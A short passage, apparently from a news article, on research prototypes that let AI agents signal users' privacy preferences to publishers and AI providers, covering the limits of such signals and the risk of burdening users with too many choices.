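These are research prototypes, and no law requires companies to adopt them. The two main standards for connecting agents to tools and to each other have no dedicated field for privacy preferences, so the researchers had to use a general-purpose one. Signals also work only if the recipient honours them. When an agent consulted eight publishers, those that honoured the preference stopped recording its visits, but the AI provider's record remained almost unchanged. Users can inspect their own computers to see whether an agent has kept their data, but they have to trust what a cloud company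 tells them about its servers.

More preferences also mean more decisions for users. Kochar and colleagues warn that agents could repeat the "cookie banner deluge", and they leave ways of reducing the burden to future user studies.
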